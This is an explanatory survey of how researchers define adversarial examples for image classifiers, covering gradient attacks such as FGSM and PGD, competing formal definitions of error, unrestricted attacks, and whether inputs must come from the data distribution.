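# Definitions of adversarial examples: attacks that match the data distribution and attacks that are unconstrained

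## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, and return one of a fixed set of labels. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see. GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, then labelled the picture a gibbon.

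Researchers agree that the altered panda is an adversarial example, but they disagree about what makes it one. Some point to the tiny change and others to the attacker's intention. The disagreement matters in practice because attackers can do more than add faint noise to a photograph. They can also photograph a real object in an odd setting, generate an image from scratch, or submit an image with no recognizable content.

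### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An image with n such numbers is therefore a point in an n-dimensional space, and a classifier assigns one of k labels to every point in that space. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a chain of simple functions. The last of these functions produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into confidences:

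pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

If the logits are 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "fox", the confidences are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier returns "dog". The confidences always add up to 100%, so a classifier with only these three labels returns one of them even for a picture of a bus.

The functions in the chain contain adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. Developers collect examples and their true labels, which in this section means the labels that people gave to the original images. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the true label. One common choice is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the true label, which is 0.17 for the picture above if it shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed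 slightly. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats these steps many times.

After training a model, developers measure its accuracy on a separate test set. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that this procedure assumes training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution, called the data distribution. A test accuracy of 99% therefore describes average performance on inputs from that distribution, and gives developers very little information about inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

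Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that an attacker can break both parts of the assumption, by choosing unusual inputs and by finding one input that the classifier gets wrong and submitting it repeatedly. A classifier that errs on one test image in a hundred may then err on everything the attacker sends. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), concludes that this weakness is unsurprising, since ordinary training minimises average loss and takes no account of an adversary.

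### The norm ball and gradient attacks

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, while a gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The adjustment needs some limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace an image of a dog with an image of a cat, and "cat" would be the right answer.

Attacks are usually norm-bounded, which means they may move an input x by at most a distance ε. The set of points within that distance of x is called a norm ball. Three common measures of distance are L₀, which counts the pixels that changed; L₂, the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs; and L∞, the largest change to any single value.

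According to Goodfellow, the ball's purpose is to mark how far a label can be trusted, not to keep the change invisible. Having people label every image an attack produces would be too expensive, so researchers copy the true label from the nearest labeled image and trust the copy within the ball. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. The choice of norm also matters. In one comparison of handwritten digits, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in L₂, while random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8 and left it clearly a 4. An L₂ ball wide enough to contain the noisy 4 could therefore also contain a different digit. In L∞, the noise moved the image by 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart.

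A linear classifier shows how changes this small can flip a label. Suppose each image has 100,000 colour values from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s, which is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit. With two labels, softmax gives "cat" a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One photo of a dog scores −2, so the classifier returns "dog" with 88% confidence.

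An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 0.005 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. That is little more than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change adds only 0.00005 to the score, but 100,000 of them add 5. The new score is 3, and the classifier returns "cat" with 95% confidence. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.016.

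Goodfellow and colleagues put this in general form. If the weights have average size m, the score can shift by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no single value moves by more than ε. A neural network has no single set of weights from pixel to score, so they used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. It shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter value would raise or lower the loss. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

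x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and sign keeps only whether it is positive or negative at each pixel. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A small neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

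The authors took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a serious objection to that explanation, reporting measurements in which the output of real networks bends more along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The attack works whether or not the explanation is correct.

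Bending does limit a one-step attack, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide further out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

If a step moves the image outside the norm ball, the projection Π returns it to the ball. For an L∞ ball, this means limiting the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

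### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong label, the target class. In the formulas above, an untargeted attacker changes the input to raise the loss for the true label, while a targeted attacker changes it to lower the loss for the target class. Goodfellow gives the example of a secure building with face recognition at the door, where an intruder gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with access. Targeted attacks are harder in principle, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes neural networks as vulnerable to them, in that an attacker can take an input and any target class and find a similar input that the network assigns to that class.

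Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which an attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute directly. This is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can typically only submit inputs and read the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides black-box attacks by the kind of answer the system returns. If it returns confidences, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and watching the confidence in "cat" rise or fall. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

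An attacker without access to the real system's gradient can also train a substitute classifier, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the results to the real system. This often works because classifiers trained for the same task frequently get the same inputs wrong, a phenomenon called transfer.

### How the term changed

Researchers were already getting past linear spam filters in 2004 by altering the text of e-mails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and used it only for images that had been classified correctly before an imperceptibly small change. They started from an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change, measured in L₂, that would produce a label of their choice. The changes to their sample photographs were almost impossible to see, but the network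 labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

That definition required the change to be small because the discovery was that small changes could cause errors. People had assumed that a network which generalises well would treat near-identical images alike. The paper also showed that the failure had little to do with noise in general. Networks correctly labelled 51% of handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none of the digits with changes about a sixteenth as large made for the specific network.

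The 2014 paper with the panda kept the narrow sense. The broad sense appeared in February 2017 in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, an OpenAI blog post by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others. The post counts as an adversarial example any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with an attacker as the designer. This definition doesn't limit the size of the change or require a starting image.

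Goodfellow, who had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, defended the newer wording a year later but conceded that the field had no standard definition. One of the three points he stressed is that an adversarial example does not require a small change to an input. He had photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". He counts the unaltered photo as an adversarial example because he went looking for a setting that would mislead the model. It seems to follow that the same photo would not count if it had been taken by someone who only wanted a picture of an apple.

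He also insists that a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, which may differ from human perception. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether numbers are prime. Arithmetic determines the right answer, and people in a hurry would often get it wrong. The distinction mattered for their own experiment, in which they showed 38 people images for about a fifteenth of a second each and found that perturbations built to mislead ten neural networks also swayed the people's answers. If "mistake" meant disagreement with human judgement, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human. For photographs, though, even they used the label people had given the clean image, and assumed that the perturbation was too small to change it.

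An input designed to fool a model still counts as an adversarial example if the model classifies it correctly. This makes it possible to measure a defence by the model's error rate on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their digit classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% both before and after retraining, and no defence could lower it.

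*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also adopts the broad definition, reasoning that what matters is who supplied the input, not any special property of it. The paper then classifies the inputs an attacker may submit, from indistinguishable changes to any input at all. The European Union's AI Act uses similar wording in its text on robustness and cybersecurity, which refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

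The narrow sense is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted change to a natural input. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) says this type of definition is often the most intuitive and widely accepted, but points out that if two neighbouring images receive different labels, each is a small change away from the other, so distance alone does not determine which is adversarial. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that induces an error, which appears to exclude the apple in the bag and every attack that fails.

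### Four images labelled "cat"

Suppose that a classifier returns "cat" with high confidence for each of these inputs:

- a photo of a dog, to which an attacker has added noise too faint to see;
- a photo of a dog exactly as it came out of the camera;
- a realistic picture of a dog that never existed, which an attacker produced with an image generator;
- pure static, in which nobody can see an animal of any kind.

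Which of the four images are adversarial examples? The noisy photo has an original to compare it with, unlike the generated dog. The camera photo may have come from an attacker who searched for it, or from the dog's owner, with no intent to attack the classifier. It is unclear whether the static has a true label that "cat" would contradict.

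## Which formal definitions compete, and when do they disagree?

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog until a classifier labels it "cat". Whether this counts as an error depends on what the researcher compares "cat" with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identified three comparisons in the literature and showed that they can disagree.

Write h for the classifier and c for the function that gives the true label. The attacker starts with an input x and turns it into x′. The altered input is an adversarial example under the definition called

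- prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x), meaning that the classifier's answer has changed;
- corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the answer is wrong for the original input;
- error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the answer is wrong for the altered input.

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. Under the error-region definition, an attacker succeeds by moving x into that set.

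Researchers use each definition to measure two things. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has at least one adversarial example within a distance r. For the error-region definition, this is

Riskᵣ(h, c) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

where x comes from the data distribution and d is the distance. With r = 0, the formula gives the classifier's ordinary error rate. Robustness is the average distance from a random input to its nearest adversarial example, so a higher number is better.

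The definitions require different information. A researcher can measure prediction change by running the classifier on both inputs, without any true labels. The corrupted-instance definition requires c(x), which comes with any labelled test set. The error-region definition requires c(x′), the true label of an input the attacker created. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) say that researchers usually cannot measure error-region risk because they lack c(x′), so the paper uses the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. They accept the other two as possible ways to estimate error-region risk when c(x′) is unavailable.

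All three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original correctly, h(x) = c(x), and the alteration left the true label unchanged, c(x′) = c(x). The panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon meets both conditions. Researchers use a small norm ball to keep the true label unchanged, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a number, and its true label is 1 if the number is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A classifier has learned a slightly wrong threshold and returns 1 only for inputs of at least 0.1. The table shows three moves against this classifier, then one against a classifier with a threshold of 0 and one against a classifier with a threshold of −0.1.

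| Classifier's threshold | Move | True label | Classifier's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.05 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to −0.05 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0.05 to −0.05 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | yes | yes | no |
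| −0.1 | 0.05 to −0.05 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 | no | no | yes |

The move from 0.2 to 0.05 is an adversarial example under every definition, because the true label stays at 1 while the classifier's output switches to 0. The move from 0.2 to −0.05 also crosses the true boundary, so the output of 0 is correct. It still counts under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the output with the original point's label of 1. The move from 0.05 to 0.15 corrects a mistake, but it counts under the prediction-change definition because the output changes.

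A classifier with its threshold at 0 labels every number on the line correctly. Moving 0.05 to −0.05 changes its answer, as it should, yet −0.05 counts as an adversarial example under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Any classifier that returns more than one label has a boundary, so inputs near that boundary are always vulnerable in this sense. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has zero adversarial risk and infinite robustness, because there is no error for the attacker to reach.

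With the threshold at −0.1, the same move from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the true label from 1 to 0, but the classifier still returns 1, which is now wrong. Only the error-region definition counts this as an adversarial example. A researcher who looked only for changed answers would conclude that the attack had failed.

### How large the gap can be

To find out how far apart the definitions can be, Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of n bits. The distribution is uniform, so each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The true label is 1 only if certain bits are all 1. The classifier follows a rule of the same kind, but may check the wrong bits or too many of them. If |c| is the number of bits in the true rule and |h| the number in the classifier's rule, the average number of bits an attacker must flip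 is

- exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) under prediction change;
- between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2 under corrupted instance;
- between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|h|, |c|) under error region, provided the two rules differ.

The true rule matters for the error-region result but hardly at all for the others. Suppose the true rule returns 1 only when two particular bits are both 1, and the classifier returns 1 only when those two and eight others are all 1. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker usually has to turn every 0 among the ten bits into a 1, which takes about five flips on average. To cause a mistake, the attacker usually only has to set the two shared bits to 1, which takes about one flip on average. The true label is then 1, but the classifier still returns 0 because at least one of the other eight bits is 0. Prediction change therefore makes the classifier look about five times as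 robust as it is.

The definitions also disagreed for Find-S, a standard learning algorithm. It starts with a rule that checks every bit, and drops a bit whenever a training example labelled 1 has a 0 in that position. It was trained on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits. When the true rule checked 20 bits or more, examples labelled 1 were so rare (at most about one in a million) that the training set almost never contained any, and the algorithm therefore kept all 100 bits. The resulting classifier was very accurate because the right answer for a random string was nearly always 0. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the number of bits in the true rule, or 10 flips for a 20-bit rule. A second algorithm, which learns short rules, produced much smaller differences between the definitions.

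The team also proved a limit on robustness that holds for every classifier and every labelling rule under the uniform distribution. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker can change a string into one it gets wrong by flipping about 1.17√n bits on average. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or just over 1% of the string. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest number of strings that can lie within a given distance of a set of known size. It implies that most strings are fairly close to an error, even when errors are rare. The proof does not show that an attacker could find these errors efficiently, and it does not cover the distributions that photos or voices come from.

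### When the true label changes and the answer does not

The move from 0.05 to −0.05 against the classifier with threshold −0.1 has a counterpart in images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) reported that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard datasets without changing the network's internal activations. They described networks as too sensitive to task-irrelevant changes and too invariant to many relevant ones.

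*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a definition that limits the perturbation to a norm ball. Starting from a correctly classified x, an invariance-based adversarial example is an x′ within distance ε such that h(x′) = h(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x). The altered input must also have a recognisable label, so turning a digit into a smudge does not count. Without the distance limit, an attacker who started from an 8 could submit any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

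A classifier that gives every input the same label resists every attack that tries to change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this example to show that this kind of robustness alone is weak evidence that a classifier works well. They also give a less extreme example, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small perturbations, but it can also remove strokes that a person sees clearly. An image of a 1 and an image of a 4 can become identical after rounding, so the classifier must give them the same label.

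A test with synthetic data shows why researchers need to look for both failures. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The true label is the sphere that a point lies on, so the researchers could measure every error exactly. Their classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but was still almost 100% accurate on test points. An attacker could take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ignored coordinates until it lay on the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer would not change. From the outer sphere, the attacker could shrink the other 490 coordinates, enlarge the ignored ones to compensate, and change the answer without leaving the sphere. Neither attack worked when started from the other sphere.

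For images, Tramèr and colleagues had to rely on human judgment. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their algorithm searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then changed the original to look more like that neighbour. In the L₀ version of the attack, it kept only the changes to groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, and successful examples differed from the originals in about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In the L∞ version, it moved each pixel towards the neighbour by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor.

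Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original. The L₀ attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images. The automated L∞ attack succeeded on 21% with ε = 0.3 and 37% with ε = 0.4, while the images made by hand succeeded 26% and 88% of the time at the same two values of ε. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so confusion about ordinary digits does not explain these results.

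Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks did worse on these images than an undefended network. On images that the L₀ attack had successfully changed, the undefended network matched human labels 80% of the time, and the five defended ones between 27% and 58%. On successful automated L∞ images with ε = 0.4, the undefended network matched human labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defence called Binary-ABS, which had 60% accuracy in conventional tests at that distance. These figures rest on a few dozen images each, and the L∞ comparison looks less secure than the L₀ one because an undefended network in the 2019 study by Jacobsen and colleagues also got every successful L∞ image wrong at ε = 0.3. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against increasingly large perturbations. Networks trained against larger perturbations matched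 human labels less often on the invariance-based images.

Zhang and colleagues' certified defence comes with a proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, the classifier returns the test label for every altered image within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that distance, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the people who had looked at the altered images on only 63% of these images and only 12% of the 50 handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it compares h(x′) with c(x), so it bounds the corrupted-instance risk and does not bound errors on images whose true label has changed.

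A smaller ε would have avoided some of these errors, but no single value can avoid both kinds. Let ε* be the distance from x to the closest image with a different true label. If the norm does not match human perception, another image may be further from x than ε* and still have the same label as x. A classifier robust only up to ε* may get that image wrong, while one robust beyond ε* misclassifies the closest image whose label did change. Photographs show this mismatch with perception. In one pair of images, an L₂ change of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was almost impossible to see.

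An ideal distance would always put two inputs with the same label closer together than two inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could correctly classify any new input by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The digit comparison that Goodfellow used to support the L∞ norm has the same weakness. The closest pair of different digits in that comparison was 0.76 apart, which is more than the ball's radius of 0.4 but less than twice that radius, so the balls around the two digits overlap. The image halfway between the digits is 0.38 from each, so it lies in both balls but cannot have both labels.

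These experiments used MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset on which researchers could train classifiers to withstand large norm-bounded changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem to appear with photographs once such training worked on them. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem on MNIST, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and even an unlimited number of them might never include images like the altered ones.

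### Definitions without a norm ball

If a norm is a poor guide to the true label, one option is to drop it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any x in O for which h(x) ≠ c(x), where O is the set of all images that look realistic to people and c(x) is the label people give x. The definition does not require an original image, a distance or an attacker, so an ordinary test error qualifies.

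To measure c, the team asked five crowd workers to label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could also say that an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the known labels. The team chose tasks with simple labels, and majority votes would probably be less reliable for harder tasks, such as telling apart similar breeds of dog.

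*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same formula but lets O contain any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. For a photo classifier, a child's drawing of a bright green dog would be in O under this definition but not under the one by Song and colleagues. This definition is also easier to apply, because people only need to name what they see, not judge whether it looks real. Crowd workers still have to check the labels, because in the paper's untargeted attack on a certified digit classifier, they saw the digit that the image generator had aimed for in only 80% of cases.

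Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, take the true label from the data distribution p instead of from people. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version x′ of an input x with label y, such that

h(x′) ≠ y, and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

Here p(y | x′) is the probability that an input identical to x′ has the label y. Suppose 60% of images identical to a certain smudged digit are 5s and the rest are 6s. The true label is then 5, even if most people would read the digit as a 6. The definition requires y to remain the most probable label after the change, so an attack that changes the true label does not count.

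Stutz and colleagues use this requirement to question a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, on one synthetic task, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The attacker in that proof may change the true label, so some of the answers counted as errors are correct. Diochnos and colleagues trace the same result to the corrupted-instance definition. The proof may still hold for classifiers that have to recover the original label of a corrupted input, but it does not show that accurate classifiers must make mistakes.

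Nobody knows p for real photographs. The team could calculate it exactly only for images of letters that they had generated from fonts. For real datasets, they trained a separate image generator for each class and assumed that everything it produced belonged to that class. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on the generator, and the researchers acknowledge that some outputs were not strictly on the true manifold. The definition also doesn't give a usable label for inputs that the distribution never produces. If p(x′) is zero, so is p(x′, y), and p(y | x′) is zero divided by zero. A photo with adversarial noise may well be such an input, even though people can easily recognize what it shows.

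Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, return to human judgement but add a test of whether people notice the change. They start from an image that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier gets right. The attacker then changes it in some way that a pixel norm does not define, for example by recolouring a wall in the background. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

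1. The label that people most often give to the altered image is the same as for the original.
2. The classifier returns a different label.
3. The average rating of how modified the altered images look differs from the average for the originals by no more than a tolerance Δ.

The researchers set Δ at 0.2 points on their rating scale. They compare altered images with the originals, so an altered image may be blurry or badly lit if the originals were too. A survey can measure all three conditions, though it needs many ratings to estimate the averages well. Oddly, the definition depends on how the attacker made the image, so two images with identical pixels could receive different verdicts if one came from a recolouring attack and the other from a norm-bounded one.

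### Do the definitions nest?

*NatADiff* (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2025) arranges these definitions from narrow to broad in three sets, and states that each set contains the one before it. Natural adversarial examples are natural images with h(x) ≠ c(x). Norm-bounded ones have the form x + δ, where x is a natural image, δ is no larger than ε and h(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ). The third set, which the paper calls "unconstrained", contains every allowable image that the classifier gets wrong.

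Natural errors fall inside the norm-bounded set only because δ may be zero, so an unaltered photo counts as a perturbed one. A classifier with no norm-bounded adversarial examples therefore has no natural errors either. But natural errors are not always included under Song and colleagues' definition, which requires a norm-bounded example to lie near a correctly classified test image with the same true label. A misclassified photo cannot be its own starting point, so it belongs to the norm-bounded set only if some other, correctly classified test image is almost identical to it.

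In Collins and colleagues' definition, c comes from a "perfect" human who labels every allowable image. No such person exists, so researchers must use dataset labels or surveys instead. The paper's introduction requires unconstrained attacks to stay close to natural images, but the formal set has no such condition. In the terms used here, the introduction describes unrestricted attacks, while the formula comes closer to describing unconstrained ones.

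Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, restore the attacker to the definition by requiring that someone crafted the input specifically to cause an error and succeeded. They call the result a "grounded" adversarial example if the attacker started from a benign input. Their formula takes the true label from a ground-truth function but does not specify how to measure it.

The table applies the definitions to the four images from the first section, all of which the classifier labels "cat". It assumes that the classifier was right about the dog photo before the attacker added noise, and that the noise stays within the norm ball.

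| Definition | Dog photo with faint noise | Unaltered dog photo | Generated dog | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | yes | no | no original to compare | no original to compare |
| Corrupted instance, error region | yes | yes, with a zero change | no original to start from | no original to start from |
| Song and colleagues; Dunn and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stutz and colleagues | no, if the noise leaves the manifold | yes, with a zero change | only if made from a real image | no |
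| Fazlija and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Collins and colleagues, norm-bounded set | yes | yes, with a zero change | no, unless close to a natural image | no |
| Collins and colleagues, largest set | yes | yes | yes | depends on its assigned label |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum | yes | only if someone arranged the error | yes | yes, if its true label is "none" |

None of the four images meets the definition by Fazlija and colleagues. The noisy photo comes from a norm-bounded attack, the classifier misclassified the unaltered photo to begin with, and the other two have no original image.

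Whether the static counts as an adversarial example depends on what c returns for an image of nothing. Song and colleagues leave such images outside the domain of c, so the classifier's answer cannot be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues give them a separate "garbage" label, which would make "cat" a mistake under the broad definition, but they require a robust classifier to be right only about inputs that have a real class. Collins and colleagues imagine a perfect human who has to choose one of the ordinary labels, and if that human chose "cat", the static would not be an adversarial example.

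## Must an attacker stay within the data distribution?

One way to exclude the static is to require every adversarial example to come from the data distribution. But a distribution describes how often a process produces each kind of input, and an attacker may submit only a single input. Researchers have several ways to decide whether a given input belongs to the distribution, and these often disagree.

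### What "within the distribution" could mean

The weakest test accepts any image that the distribution could produce. If sensor noise can shift any pixel by any amount, however rarely, every image has a non-zero probability and the test excludes nothing. If the noise has a limit, some images are impossible, but no collection of ordinary photos would show whether an image missing from it is impossible or only rare.

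A stricter test requires an input to have a minimum density. Density is probability per unit of volume, and researchers use it because every exact point has a probability of zero under a continuous distribution. They can estimate it with a generative model, which learns the distribution of images from examples. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) discuss an old proposal in which a classifier refuses to label any input whose estimated density is too low.

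Researchers can also measure how far an input is from the data manifold, the thin region of input space where they assume natural inputs lie. Serban and colleagues explain that moving along the manifold of a handwritten digit might rotate or shift the digit, while most of the surrounding space contains no valid input. Whether an input passes the test depends on how much distance the test allows. A dog photo with faint adversarial noise is probably off the manifold, but it is at most ε from the original photo, so it passes a test that allows a distance of ε.

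Researchers who create the data themselves, for example by drawing letters from fonts, can check whether an input came from that process. But an attacker can still choose which of its outputs to submit. The "test set attack" submits a single misclassified test image over and over. Each submission is a genuine sample, but the submissions as a whole do not match the data distribution.

A set-level score would notice the repetition. The best-known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers use mainly to judge image generators. They run two sets of images through a network called Inception, which turns each image into a list of feature values. They then compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and compare them:

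FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Ten thousand copies of one misclassified photo would have a high FID against ordinary photos, because the copies don't vary. But replacing one photo in ten thousand with static would hardly change the FID, so a low FID doesn't show that any particular image is realistic.

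The last option is to ask people whether an input looks real. Fenaux and Kerschbaum express this as a game with a "distinguisher", a person or system that tries to flag adversarial inputs. Its success is measured by the gap between the shares of adversarial and benign inputs it flags. If reviewers flag 12% of an attacker's images and 10% of ordinary photos, the gap is two percentage points. Like FID, the gap is a property of a set of inputs. It also depends on the distinguisher, since people would accept the dog photo with faint noise, while a detector trained on such noise might not.

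### Why high density does not mean typical

Minimum density is perhaps the most natural of these tests, but it can fail badly when an input consists of thousands of numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.

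A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every value is 0. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 3,072. The distance is therefore usually close to √3072, or about 55.4, and around 96% of samples lie at a distance between 54 and 57 from the origin.

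The density at the origin is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density at a distance of 55.4. Samples still almost never fall near the origin, because there is so little space there. A ball with half that radius has 2^3072, or about 10^925, times less volume, which far outweighs the higher density. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell, which is an example of a typical set. If the origin represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but samples almost never look like it.

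Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether an input's density is typical, not whether it is high. For a single input, their test computes

|−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the distribution, and rejects x if the result exceeds a threshold. For the Gaussian, the result is half the gap between 3,072 and the squared distance from the origin. The origin scores 1,536 and fails.

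However, a point whose 3,072 values are all exactly 1 scores 0 and passes, even though it represents another plain image that random sampling would practically never produce. An attacker who knows the test could also aim for the right density. For real images, the typical set is also hard to define. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the idea is difficult to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components.

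Density also depends on how a computer stores the data. Suppose a pixel's brightness v is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so its density is the same everywhere. If the file stores v², the density of the stored value is 1/(2v), which is nine times as high for a dark pixel with v = 0.1 as for a bright one with v = 0.9. The pictures have not changed, but dark ones would now pass a density threshold more easily. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) concludes that density-based tests can fail even when the density estimate is exactly right.

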